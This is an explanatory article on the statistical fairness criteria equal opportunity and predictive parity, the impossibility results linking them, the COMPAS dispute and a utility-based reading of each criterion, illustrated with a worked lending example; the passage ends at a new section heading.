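# Equal opportunity and predictive parity: which group utilities each makes equal, and which decision rule each requires

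## Comparing people with the same outcome or people given the same decision

Equal opportunity and predictive parity are two statistical criteria for judging whether yes-or-no decisions treat groups of people fairly. They apply when someone has to decide before knowing the outcome. A bank grants or refuses a loan without knowing whether the applicant will repay, and a judge rules on bail without knowing whether the defendant will commit another crime. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to. Predictive parity requires that the people who get loans repay at the same rate in every group. Even a careful lender will usually violate both if it applies the same rule to everyone, using scores that mean the same thing in every group.

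In the 1960s and 1970s, long before machine learning researchers encountered the problem, researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once (Smola and Smola, *The Pokémon Theorem*, 2026). The current literature dates from 2016, when a dispute over criminal risk scores brought the question to public attention.

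### One bank, two groups, one threshold

Suppose a bank has loan applicants from two groups, A and B. Each applicant has a true outcome, Y, which is 1 if they would repay a loan and 0 if they would default. The bank's decision about each applicant, D, is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. We distinguish the bank, as decision maker, from the applicant, as decision subject, because their gains and losses differ. The bank cannot see Y, but it has a score, p, which estimates the probability that Y=1.

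Suppose the score is calibrated, so that it matches the actual frequency: of the people scored 0.6 in each group, 60% would repay, and likewise for every other score. (Usage varies. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, call this well-calibration, and keep the plain word for the weaker condition that people with the same score repay equally often in both groups, whatever number the score happens to be.)

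Each group has 100 applicants, each with a score of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3. Group A has 50, 30 and 20 applicants at these scores, and Group B has 20, 30 and 50. The bank gains 1 on every loan that is repaid and loses 1 on every default, so approving someone with score p brings it p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This is positive when p is above 0.5, so with no fairness constraint the bank does best to approve everyone above 0.5 in both groups. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) gives the cut-off for other gains and losses as −β/(α − β), where α is what the bank gains by approving a repayer instead of refusing them, and β is what it gains by approving a defaulter instead of refusing them, which is normally negative.

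Because the scores are calibrated, we can calculate how many repayers to expect at each score. Among A's 80 approvals, we expect 45 repayers from the 50 people at 0.9 and 18 from the 30 people at 0.6. Repeating this for every cell gives the four-cell table that the rest of the analysis uses.

| | Would repay (Y=1) | Would default (Y=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (D=1) | True positives: 63 in A, 36 in B | False positives: 17 in A, 14 in B | 80 in A, 50 in B |
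| Refused (D=0) | False negatives: 6 in A, 15 in B | True negatives: 14 in A, 35 in B | 20 in A, 50 in B |
| Total | 69 in A, 51 in B | 31 in A, 49 in B | 100 in each |

The bank earns 63 − 17 = 46 on group A and 36 − 14 = 22 on group B, or 68 in all.

Six fractions taken from this table make up the whole vocabulary of the subject.

| Rate | What it divides by what | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
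| Base rate | All repayers / everyone | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Selection rate | All approved / everyone | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Approved repayers / all repayers | 63/69 = 0.913 | 36/51 = 0.706 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Approved repayers / all approved | 63/80 = 0.7875 | 36/50 = 0.72 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Approved defaulters / all defaulters | 17/31 = 0.548 | 14/49 = 0.286 |
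| False omission rate (FOR) | Refused repayers / all refused | 6/20 = 0.30 | 15/50 = 0.30 |

TPR and PPV have the same numerator, which in group A is the 63 people who would repay and whom the bank approved. TPR divides this by the 69 who would repay, and PPV divides it by the 80 whom the bank approved. Baumann and colleagues regard this as the essential difference between the two families of criteria, since TPR and FPR describe people with the same outcome Y, while PPV and FOR describe people given the same decision D. A repayer whom the bank refuses therefore lowers TPR but isn't counted in PPV, and a defaulter whom it approves lowers PPV but doesn't affect TPR.

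Equal opportunity requires the same TPR in every group. Adding equal FPR gives separation, also known as equalised odds. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this error rate balance. Predictive parity requires the same PPV in every group, and adding equal FOR gives sufficiency. Garg and colleagues point out that some authors use "predictive parity" for the stronger condition, which also covers refused applicants.

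The bank's single threshold fails both criteria. A repayer has a 91% chance of a loan in group A and a 71% chance in group B. Approved applicants repay 79% of the time in A and 72% in B. These gaps arise because the groups' scores are distributed differently, even though a given score means the same thing in both groups. PPV is the average score of the people approved, and it is higher in A because 50 of A's 80 approvals have a score of 0.9, compared with 20 of B's 50. TPR differs because 15 of B's 51 repayers have a score of 0.3, where the bank refuses everybody, compared with 6 of A's 69.

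Chouldechova warned that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity once someone applies a threshold. Garg and colleagues constructed a case where a bank approves 60 out of 100 people in each group, yet PPV is 0.67 in one group and 0.58 in the other. The gap in error rates also appears at cut-offs other than 0.5. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a calibrated score for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the group with the higher base rate has a higher FPR and TPR at every threshold applied to both groups.

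(The equal FORs in the example are an accident of having only three scores. Everyone below the cut-off has a score of 0.3, so the refused applicants are alike in both groups. With more scores below 0.5, FOR would normally differ as well.)

### Two identities that tie the rates together

Because TPR and PPV share a numerator, each offers a way of counting the approved repayers as a fraction of the whole group. Multiply TPR by the base rate, or PPV by the selection rate, and the answer is the same:

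TPR × base rate = PPV × selection rate

Both sides of the identity equal 0.63 in group A and 0.36 in group B. Garg and colleagues obtain the identity by writing the joint probability of Y and D in two ways. It holds for any decision rule, whether the scores are good or bad. Two groups with the same TPR and the same PPV must therefore have selection rates in proportion to their base rates. If A has 69 repayers to B's 51, the bank has to approve A applicants 69/51 times as often as B applicants.

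FPR enters through the approved defaulters. As a share of the whole group they number FPR × (1 − base rate). But PPV also fixes how many of them there are: for every approved repayer there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved defaulters. Putting the two counts together and solving for FPR gives

FPR = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For group A this is 2.226 × 0.270 × 0.913 = 0.548, and for group B it is 1.041 × 0.389 × 0.706 = 0.286, as in the table. Chouldechova published the same formula but wrote the last factor as one minus the false negative rate, where the false negative rate is the share of repayers whom the bank refuses.

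### What the impossibility results rule out

In Chouldechova's argument, two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR. The last two factors in the formula are then identical, so FPR can differ only through the odds of repayment, which are the base rate divided by one minus the base rate. Those odds are 69 to 31 in group A and 51 to 49 in group B, so A's FPR must be 2.14 times B's. Predictive parity and separation therefore cannot both hold when base rates differ.

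One exception is equal base rates. The other is usually described as perfect prediction, but it is enough that no approved applicant defaults. PPV is then 1, so the middle factor in the formula is zero and FPR is zero in both groups. For example, a bank that approved only half the repayers in each group and no defaulters would have equal TPR, FPR and PPV. Its FORs would still differ, so it would fail sufficiency.

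Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding theorem for scores instead of decisions. It concerns three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for positive cases (here, repayers) in both groups, and the same average score for negative cases. The bank's numbers can be used to show the proof. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of repayers in it, 69 in A and 51 in B. Let x be the average score of a defaulter and y the average score of a repayer, and suppose these are the same in both groups. Calibration then requires 31x + 69y = 69 in group A and 49x + 51y = 51 in group B. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction, with every defaulter scoring 0 and every repayer scoring 1. If the base rates were equal, the two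 equations would be equivalent, and all three conditions could hold without perfect prediction.

In the example, repayers have an average score of 0.77 in group A and 0.62 in group B, and defaulters average 0.51 and 0.40. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the theorem also covers yes-or-no decisions. One can treat approval and refusal as two bins, each with a score equal to its share of positive cases, and calibration then becomes sufficiency.

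### What they leave open

Equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold, though people often take these results to mean that they can't. The conflict is between equal TPR, equal FPR and equal PPV. Separation requires both equal TPR and equal FPR, but equal opportunity requires only equal TPR. Garg and colleagues state that equal TPR and equal PPV can coexist with unequal base rates if equal FPR is not required.

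The bank can produce any two of the three equalities by keeping its decisions for group B the same and changing whom it approves in group A. Fractional numbers of people below are averages, which the bank could achieve by drawing lots among applicants with the same score.

| Group and rule | Approved | Of whom repay | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, everyone above 0.5 | 50 | 36 | 0.706 | 0.286 | 0.720 |
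| A, everyone above 0.5 | 80 | 63 | 0.913 | 0.548 | 0.788 |
| A, matching B's TPR and PPV | 67.6 | 48.7 | 0.706 | 0.611 | 0.720 |
| A, matching B's TPR and FPR | 57.6 | 48.7 | 0.706 | 0.286 | 0.846 |
| A, matching B's FPR and PPV | 31.6 | 22.8 | 0.330 | 0.286 | 0.720 |

The rule that satisfies both equal opportunity and predictive parity approves 67.6 applicants in group A, of whom 48.7 repay, giving a PPV of 0.72. The 67.6 applicants with the highest scores include 55.6 repayers, so approving them would give a PPV of 0.82. To lower it to 0.72, the bank must refuse some people scored 0.9 while approving some scored 0.3. For example, it could approve 32.4 of the 50 applicants at 0.9, all 30 at 0.6, and 5.3 of the 20 at 0.3. Profit on group A falls from 46 to about 30. The rule also violates what Baumann and colleagues call within-group fairness, which requires that nobody is passed over in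 favour of someone in the same group with a lower score.

Raising B to A's original rates instead is out of the question. It would take about 59 approvals with 46.6 repayers among them, and the best 59 applicants in group B include fewer than 39. So the two criteria are compatible as a matter of arithmetic, and the arithmetic has costs. (None of these rows is the best rule for a bank bound by just one of the criteria, which takes a separate calculation.)

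All of this concerns exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found, analytically and in experiments on five real datasets, that if a gap of a few percentage points is acceptable, many models come close to equal FPR, TPR and PPV at once, even when base rates differ moderately. Having few places to hand out can make this near-equality easier to reach. In the lending example, suppose the bank approves only people scored 0.9, taking all 20 in group B and 27 of the 50 in group A by lot. TPR is then 0.353 in both groups and PPV is 0.9 in both, while FPR is 0.087 in A and 0.041 in B, a gap of less than five percentage points.

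It is less clear how reassuring that finding is. A's defaulters are still 2.14 times as likely as B's to get a loan, and the gap looks small mainly because hardly any defaulters get one. Most repayers don't get one either, and profit drops from 68 to about 38. The finding also doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the tolerated gaps shrink towards zero, the data must come closer to having equal base rates or allowing perfect prediction.

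The results also take the base rates as given. In many settings, people respond to how an institution treats them, so the institution partly determines the base rates. Penn and Patty (2026) model such a case in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*. The institution first randomises some of its decisions so that TPR and FPR match across groups, and then adjusts the stakes, such as the size of a fine or a benefit, until both groups behave alike. This makes the base rates equal, and therefore PPV as well. The institution gives up another kind of equal treatment, because the same decision may now carry different consequences depending on a person's group.

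Even if two groups have equal base rates, they may not fare alike in every respect. Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ at all, a rule can pass any finite list of comparisons between them and still fail another.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The public argument began in May 2016, when the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The reporters obtained scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted any score above 4 as higher risk. In the terms used above, a new arrest is Y=1 and a higher-risk rating is D=1.

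The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* are full enough to recover every rate.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| Selection rate | 0.588 | 0.348 |
| TPR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| FPR | 0.448 | 0.235 |
| PPV | 0.630 | 0.591 |
| FOR | 0.350 | 0.288 |

ProPublica compared people with the same outcome. Among those with no new arrest, COMPAS put 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants in the higher-risk category. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, compared people with the same rating. According to Baumann and colleagues' summary, it replied that a risk scale should be tested by PPV and FOR rather than error rates, and it found the tool fair on those measures.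 On ProPublica's counts, the PPVs are close, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, while the FORs are somewhat further apart, at 35% and 29%.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. Chouldechova used the same data to argue that wherever COMPAS satisfies predictive parity, there must be some imbalance in its error rates. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) still uses the COMPAS case as the standard illustration of how the two kinds of parity diverge when base rates are unequal.

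The formula for FPR also shows how much of the gap comes from the difference in base rates. The FPR for Black defendants was 1.91 times that for white defendants. The difference in the odds of a new arrest accounts for a factor of 1.63. The higher TPR for Black defendants contributes another factor of 1.38, and their slightly higher PPV reduces the product by a factor of 0.85. The difference in base rates made a gap in at least one of these three rates unavoidable, but it did not determine the size of the FPR gap. A different rule could have shifted more of the imbalance from FPR to TPR, or the reverse.

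According to Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, the impossibility proofs turned a statistical disagreement between ProPublica and Northpointe into a philosophical one. The law has not settled it. Grazioso and colleagues observe that neither the European Union's data protection regulation nor its AI Act specifies how to measure bias. Both sides also assumed that a higher-risk rating is bad for the person who receives it, but the rates don't measure whether a decision helps or harms that person. A loan is usually good for the applicant, yet TPR and PPV are calculated from the same four cells in the same way as for a risk rating.

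## Writing down what each decision is worth to the people it affects

TPR and PPV are calculated only from counts of people. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) points out that people presumably object to a gap between groups because one group benefits less, yet parity criteria ignore how selection or rejection affects anyone's utility. In *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, Blandin and Kash (2023) trace this omission to the assumption that a positive decision is always good for the individual. Lending is one of their counterexamples, since approval helps applicants who repay and harms those who default.

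To know which group utilities a criterion makes equal, a bank has to assign a number to how much each combination of decision and outcome is worth to an applicant. With two decisions and two outcomes, it needs four numbers.

### Four numbers for the applicant

The lending example uses the following utility weights, where the first digit of each subscript is the decision and the second is the outcome.

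| | Would repay (Y=1) | Would default (Y=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (D=1) | w11 = 10 | w10 = −5 |
| Refused (D=0) | w01 = 0 | w00 = 0 |

With one change, these weights come from *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2022), which gives a reason for each. Borrowers who repay get 10 because they can use the money as they planned. Borrowers who default get −5 because they end up in debt and will find it harder to get another loan. Refused applicants who would have defaulted get 0 because they have missed nothing. Refused applicants who would have repaid get −1 in the original for the bother of applying to another bank, which Hertweck and colleagues assume will say yes. The one change is to set this last weight to 0, which keeps the arithmetic short.

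This table should include only the applicants' gains and losses, not the bank's. An applicant with score p expects 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5 from a loan and nothing from a refusal, and so breaks even at a score of one third. A loan is therefore worth 8.5 to someone scored 0.9, 4 to someone scored 0.6, and −0.5 to someone scored 0.3. The bank's gains put its break-even score at 0.5, but at these three scores the bank and the average applicant happen to want the same decision.

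The decision maker and the people affected often value the same decision differently. The bank in Hertweck and colleagues' version earns 10% interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole sum on a default, so it needs a repayment probability of about 0.91 to break even. Its applicants, on the original weights, gain from a loan at any probability above 0.31. Between 0.31 and 0.91, a loan would benefit the applicant but lose the bank money on average. Using a single set of utilities for both parties would hide this conflict.

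### A framework with four components

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) uses such weights to rebuild the standard fairness criteria from four components.

The table of weights gives the decision subjects' utility. The relevant groups, here A and B, are those between which fairness is in question. Baumann and colleagues ask that group membership be at least a plausible direct or indirect cause of differences in the outcome or the prediction. They hope this will make it harder to pass a fairness test by choosing convenient groups, though Hertweck and colleagues offer that only as a conjecture. The claim differentiator is the feature that identifies people with equal moral claims, so the comparison is between people in A and B who are alike in that respect. The pattern of justice is the rule for how utility should be distributed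 between them. Equality is one pattern, and making the worst-off group as well off as possible is another.

If J stands for the claim differentiator and j for the value of it that matters, equality requires that

expected utility of people in A with J = j  =  expected utility of people in B with J = j

Every standard criterion uses the pattern of equality. Equal opportunity uses the true outcome as the claim differentiator, and the bank compares people with Y=1. Predictive parity uses the decision, and the bank compares people with D=1. It is a moral question which of these people have a claim to equal treatment, and the algebra below does not depend on the answer.

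### From equal rates to equal utility

For one applicant with decision d and outcome y, each either 0 or 1, utility is

u = w11·d·y + w10·d·(1 − y) + w01·(1 − d)·y + w00·(1 − d)·(1 − y)

For any one person, exactly one of the four products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the formula gives that person's weight from the table.

Now take only the people who would repay. Setting y = 1 removes the two terms that contain (1 − y), and leaves w11·d + w01·(1 − d). The average of d among repayers is the share of them whom the bank approves, which is the TPR. So a repayer's expected utility is

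w11·TPR + w01·(1 − TPR) = w01 + (w11 − w01)·TPR

Suppose expected utility among repayers is the same in both groups. If w01 is also the same for both groups, we can subtract it from both sides of the equation. If w11 is the same for both groups too, and differs from w01, we can then divide both sides by w11 − w01, which shows that the TPRs are equal. The steps are reversible, so under these conditions equal opportunity is equivalent to equal expected utility among repayers (Baumann and colleagues, Proposition 4.3).

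Proposition 4.4 is the counterpart for approved applicants. Setting d = 1 leaves w11·y + w10·(1 − y), and the average of y among approved applicants is the PPV. Their expected utility is

w11·PPV + w10·(1 − PPV) = w10 + (w11 − w10)·PPV

By the same steps, equal PPV means equal expected utility among approved applicants, provided that both groups have the same w11 and w10 and that w11 ≠ w10.

Baumann and colleagues prove matching results for FPR and FOR. The last two columns of the table give the expected utilities in the lending example when the bank approves everyone above 0.5.

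| Rate | People compared | Their expected utility | Weights that must differ | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | Would repay | w01 + (w11 − w01)·TPR | w11 and w01 | 9.13 | 7.06 |
| PPV | Approved | w10 + (w11 − w10)·PPV | w11 and w10 | 6.81 | 5.80 |
| FPR | Would default | w00 + (w10 − w00)·FPR | w10 and w00 | −2.74 | −1.43 |
| FOR | Refused | w00 + (w01 − w00)·FOR | w01 and w00 | 0 | 0 |

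(One sentence in Baumann and colleagues gives w11 = w01 = 1 as the weights that turn expected utility into TPR. This must be a slip, since those weights break the proposition's own condition. The weights that work are w11 = 1 and w01 = 0.)

Each row uses only two of the four weights, and only w11 appears in both. A bank doesn't need to know how bad a default is if it cares about repayers, or how bad a refusal is if it cares about approved applicants.

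The gap in utility equals the gap in the rate multiplied by the difference between the two weights. For repayers that difference is 10, so the TPR gap of 0.207 gives a utility gap of 2.07. For approved applicants it is 15, the difference between a repaid loan at 10 and a default at −5, so the PPV gap of 0.0675 gives a utility gap of 1.01. A regulator that tolerates a gap of five percentage points in either rate therefore tolerates a utility gap of 0.5 between repayers but 0.75 between approved applicants. If default were ruinous, with w10 at −50 instead of −5, a five-point gap in PPV would give a utility gap of 3.

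The FPR row has the opposite direction to the TPR row. A's defaulters are more likely to get a loan than B's, and with these weights that makes them worse off. In the FOR row, a condition fails because w01 and w00 are both 0. Refused applicants in each group get 0 whatever the FOR, so a bank that went beyond predictive parity to full sufficiency would equalise no further utility.

### What the conditions rule out

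For equal opportunity, the decision has to make a difference to people who would repay, but some published weights don't meet this condition. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a hospital decides whether to ventilate a sepsis patient, and Y=1 means that the patient survives. Survivors have a utility of 100 with or without ventilation, while patients who die have −40 with it and −20 without. Equal opportunity would equalize survivors' ventilation rates across groups, but their utility would be 100 in every group whatever the rates were.

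The problem arises from treating survival as fixed before the decision, when ventilation is meant to change it. The difference w11 − w01 measures what a decision does for a person only if the person's Y stays the same under either decision. In lending this holds by definition, because Y is whether the applicant would repay if they got the loan. Elsewhere it can be far from true. Blandin and Kash discuss people who will reoffend only if a judge sends them to prison. If an algorithm predicts that they will reoffend, and the judge imprisons them because of that prediction, the prediction will look correct in the data. Blandin and Kash's version of equal opportunity instead counts people as qualified if some available decision would turn out well both for them and for the decision maker.

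Predictive parity matters to approved applicants only if their utility depends on whether they repay. Suppose the bank wrote off bad debts and never reported them, so that a loan was worth 10 to anyone who got one. Every approved applicant in both groups would then have a utility of 10, whether the PPV was 0.9 or 0.2. Predictive parity might still matter to the bank, whose profits depend on who repays, but approved applicants' utilities would be equal without it.

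People who agree on the rates in bail decisions could still reasonably disagree about whether the condition holds, because they could choose different weights. Let D=1 be detention and Y=1 a new crime if released. If detention harms defendants by taking away their liberty, job and time with their family, the harm is the same whether or not they would have committed a crime, so w11 = w10. We could not then tell from equal PPV among detained Black and white defendants whether detention was harder on one group. But someone who thinks detention is worse for a person who would have stayed out of trouble will set w10 below w11, and on that view equal PPV does equalise something that defendants have reason to care about.

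### The whole group's utility, split two ways

Each criterion concerns only some of the people in a group. To see what it leaves out, one can write the expected utility of the whole group as a sum over people with each outcome:

base rate × [w11·TPR + w01·(1 − TPR)] + (1 − base rate) × [w10·FPR + w00·(1 − FPR)]

or as a sum over people given each decision:

selection rate × [w11·PPV + w10·(1 − PPV)] + (1 − selection rate) × [w01·FOR + w00·(1 − FOR)]

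Both sums cover the same four cells, so they give the same total. Under the single threshold they work out as follows.

| | Split by outcome | Split by decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.69 × 9.13 + 0.31 × (−2.74) | 0.80 × 6.81 + 0.20 × 0 | 5.45 |
| Group B | 0.51 × 7.06 + 0.49 × (−1.43) | 0.50 × 5.80 + 0.50 × 0 | 2.90 |

Equal opportunity makes the first bracket of the split by outcome the same in both groups, but the base rate that multiplies it can still differ, and so can what happens to defaulters. Predictive parity makes the first bracket of the split by decision the same, and that bracket is multiplied by the selection rate, which the bank controls. Suppose the bank kept its 80 approvals in group A and approved only 5 people in group B, chosen to repay at the same 78.75% rate as A's. Predictive parity would hold, and the expected utility of approved applicants would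 be 6.81 in both groups. Averaged over all applicants, however, expected utility would be 0.34 in group B and 5.45 in group A.

The groups' totals still differ when a rule meets both criteria. Under the rule described earlier that meets both by changing only A's approvals, group A's expected total is 3.92 and group B's is still 2.90. When w01 and w00 are 0 and the groups have equal TPR and equal PPV, the totals are always in the same ratio as the base rates, which here is 69 to 51.

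The two groups' totals are equal for every choice of weights only if both groups have the same share of people in each of the four cells. *When fairness metrics fail* (2024) proves that equal shares in three of the cells are enough, since the fourth share is whatever remains. The shares of approved and refused repayers add up to the base rate. If the base rates differ, no decision rule can make all four shares match, so one group will always do better overall under some weights.

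Equal opportunity can nevertheless be read as a comparison of whole groups, though with unusual weights. In *Protecting the Protected Group*, Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019) give every approved repayer a utility of one divided by their group's base rate, and everybody else zero. In the example this is 1.45 in A and 1.96 in B. Group A's total is then 0.63 × 1.45 = 0.913 and group B's is 0.36 × 1.96 = 0.706, which are the two TPRs. Ben-Porat and colleagues describe this as a standard rescaling in economics, which sets each group's maximum possible total to 1. Anyone who defends equal opportunity as equality between whole groups is therefore valuing a repaid loan in B at 1.35 times a repaid loan in A.

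A similar reading of predictive parity would require dividing the loan's value to the borrower by the group's selection rate. That value would then depend on how many other people in the group the bank had approved, which is hard to believe.

### When a weight differs between groups

Both propositions require the weights to be the same for A and B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that they may differ, because refusing a qualified applicant may do much more harm in a disadvantaged group, whose members have fewer alternatives, than in a group with savings and supportive relatives. Baumann and colleagues allow for such differences in a footnote, citing the economist Amartya Sen's argument that the same resources don't give everybody the same real options.

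Suppose a refused repayer in B loses 4, while one in A still loses nothing. If the bank gives both groups a TPR of 0.8, repayers in A have an expected utility of 8 and those in B have 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2. Equal opportunity holds, but expected utility among repayers is unequal. To raise B's repayers to the 9.13 that A's repayers expect under the single threshold, the bank would have to approve 94% of them, compared with 91% of A's.

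The criterion that fails depends on which weight differs between A and B. In each row below, the bank approves everyone above 0.5, and one of B's weights changes while A's stay the same.

| Weight changed for B | Repayers expect | Approved applicants expect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.13 in A, 7.06 in B | 6.81 in A, 5.80 in B |
| Refusal hurts repayers more (w01 = −4) | 9.13 in A, 5.88 in B | 6.81 in A, 5.80 in B |
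| Default hurts more (w10 = −8) | 9.13 in A, 7.06 in B | 6.81 in A, 4.96 in B |
| A repaid loan helps more (w11 = 12) | 9.13 in A, 8.47 in B | 6.81 in A, 7.24 in B |

If w01 differs between groups, equal opportunity no longer guarantees equal average utility, but predictive parity still does. The reverse is true if w10 differs, and if w11 differs, neither guarantees it. In the last row, B's approved applicants repay less often than A's but are still better off on average. If the bank raised B's PPV to match A's, their repayment rates would be equal but the utility gap would widen.

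Requiring equal expected utility still makes sense for any weights, but when the weights differ, it can't be checked by comparing a rate. A bank that believes they differ should compare the utilities themselves. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) compares groups this way, using continuous utility values instead of shares of positive decisions.

People within a group also differ. For example, some need a larger loan than others, and Ben-Porat and colleagues propose a version of equal opportunity that weights each repayer by how much they need.

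### Where the weights come from

Hertweck and colleagues suggest that a bank could ask representatives of the applicants, or experts in social science and philosophy, to agree on the weights through discussion. They would need to judge only two of the four weights, because utility has no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to all four weights, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes whether two groups' utilities are equal. If w00 and w11 differ, they can therefore be fixed at 0 and 1, and the other two weights expressed relative to them. The example's weights become 1, −0.5, 0 and 0. The representatives then have to judge how bad a default is compared with how good a repaid loan is, and how bad a mistaken refusal is on the same scale.

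Some fields already have a unit for measuring what a decision is worth to someone. Baumann and colleagues consider a cancer drug that cures everyone who takes it but leaves some patients with serious side effects. They measure the results in disability-adjusted life years, a standard measure of the burden of disease. Treatment without side effects is the reference point, at 0. Going untreated for a year is a loss of 0.4, and treatment with side effects is a loss of 0.8. With these values, a patient can expect to benefit from the drug only if their chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%.

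A shared scale assumes that utility is comparable between people, an assumption that economists who study the fair division of goods usually avoid. Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, think it is often acceptable in machine learning, where utility may stand for money or for the chance of getting the decision one prefers. They also normalise each person's utilities to add up to 1 across the possible decisions, which makes people comparable by stipulation. If refusal is worth 0 to two applicants, approval is worth 1 to each of them, even if one needs the loan to keep a home and the other wants a newer car. This step could remove any group-specific weight of the kind that Gupta and colleagues worry about.

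Hertweck and colleagues define utility as what people have reason to desire, which may not match what the applicants themselves want, and they say that a practical method for eliciting the weights has yet to be developed. They chose the weights 10, −5, −1 and 0 themselves, for what they call a highly simplified example. Gupta and colleagues later used the same four numbers in experiments on a German credit dataset, and multiplied them by ten for another lender's data. They state that the constants are illustrative, but reusing made-up numbers can turn them into a convention. Leaving the weights unstated is no more neutral, because a bank that adopts either criterion to equalise applicants' utility is already assuming that the relevant weights are the same for everyone.

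Ben-Porat and colleagues study what happens when a regulator's assumed utilities are wrong, which they regard as unavoidable. They show that a fairness constraint built on the wrong utilities can leave the disadvantaged group worse off than no constraint at all, but that it helps that group as long as the assumed and actual utilities agree on which group is disadvantaged. It is much easier to identify the disadvantaged group than to get the weights right. In the example, group B is worse off overall unless a repaid loan is worth more than about 17 to its members, compared with 10 to group A's. However, Ben-Porat and colleagues simplify their presentation by assuming that nobody expects to lose from a loan given their characteristics. Applicants scored 0.3 do expect to lose, so the bank would have to check separately whether a constraint led it to approve them.

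When the weights are uncertain, an analyst can report how much the conclusion depends on them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares judges' bail decisions with those a risk assessment tool would make alone, weighting a false positive at every value from 0.01 to 100 times a false negative. With failure to appear in court as the outcome, the judges do better than the tool when a false positive has at least 1.63 times the weight of a false negative. *Triage Score* (2026) reports bail results for a grid of values, varying the weight given to cash bail, the weight given to a crime committed under it, and a parameter for regret. These weights are an evaluator's, and a defendant's could be quite different, but the same method applies.

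In the bank's case, B's repayers do worse than A's, and B's approved applicants do worse than A's, whatever the exact numbers, as long as the weights are the same for both groups and approval with repayment is the best of the four results. If a refusal is worth 0, the gap between repayers is also larger than the gap between approved applicants, unless a default harms an applicant more than about twice as much as a repaid loan benefits them. These conclusions are more sensitive to weights that differ between groups. If a repaid loan is worth 11.5 to people in B and 10 to people in A, B's approved applicants are already better off than A's.

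## Choosing whose utilities should be equal

An applicant who would have repaid, but whom the bank refused, may have a grievance. So may an applicant who got a loan, defaulted and ended up in debt. Equal opportunity leaves out the defaulter, and predictive parity leaves out the refused applicant. To choose between the criteria, the bank has to decide which applicants have equal claims on it, as well as knowing which expected utility each criterion equalises.

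### Equal claims for people who would repay

Hardt, Price and Srebro, who proposed equal opportunity in 2016, started by criticizing a simpler rule that gives every group the same selection rate. Baer and colleagues quote their two criticisms. First, a bank could obey the rule by approving qualified applicants in one group and random applicants in the other. Second, when base rates differ, even a bank that foresaw every outcome would have to refuse some repayers or approve some defaulters. Comparing only people with the same outcome avoids this second problem, because a bank with perfect foresight would approve every repayer and TPR would be 1 in both groups.

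The problem of random selection remains unless FPR must be equal too. Suppose the bank keeps its 80 approvals in group A, stops assessing applicants in group B, and gives each of them a 91.3% chance of a loan by lottery. TPR is then 0.913 in both groups, so equal opportunity holds. But about 45 of group B's 91 borrowers default, and the group's average utility falls from 2.90 to 2.42.

In *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, Leben (2020) interprets equal opportunity as a principle of desert, under which people have a claim to a benefit because they are qualified for it. In lending, all 120 repayers would have an equal claim to a loan, and the bank shouldn't mistakenly reject a larger share of repayers in one group than in the other, as it does in group B under the single threshold.

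Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* offers a different argument. According to Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Hellman objects to unequal error rates when they imply that wrongly punishing someone matters more, relative to wrongly letting someone off, for one group than for another. One way to look for this is to divide FPR by the false negative rate. On ProPublica's counts for COMPAS, the result is 1.60 for Black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants, so the mistakes leaned towards overrating risk for Black defendants and underrating it for white defendants.

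According to Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman regards a gap in this ratio as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof. This caution is justified, because in the lending example the ratio is 6.3 in group A and 0.97 in group B, even though the bank applied a threshold of 0.5 to everyone and so gave both kinds of mistake the same weight in both groups.

### Nobody knows the outcome in advance

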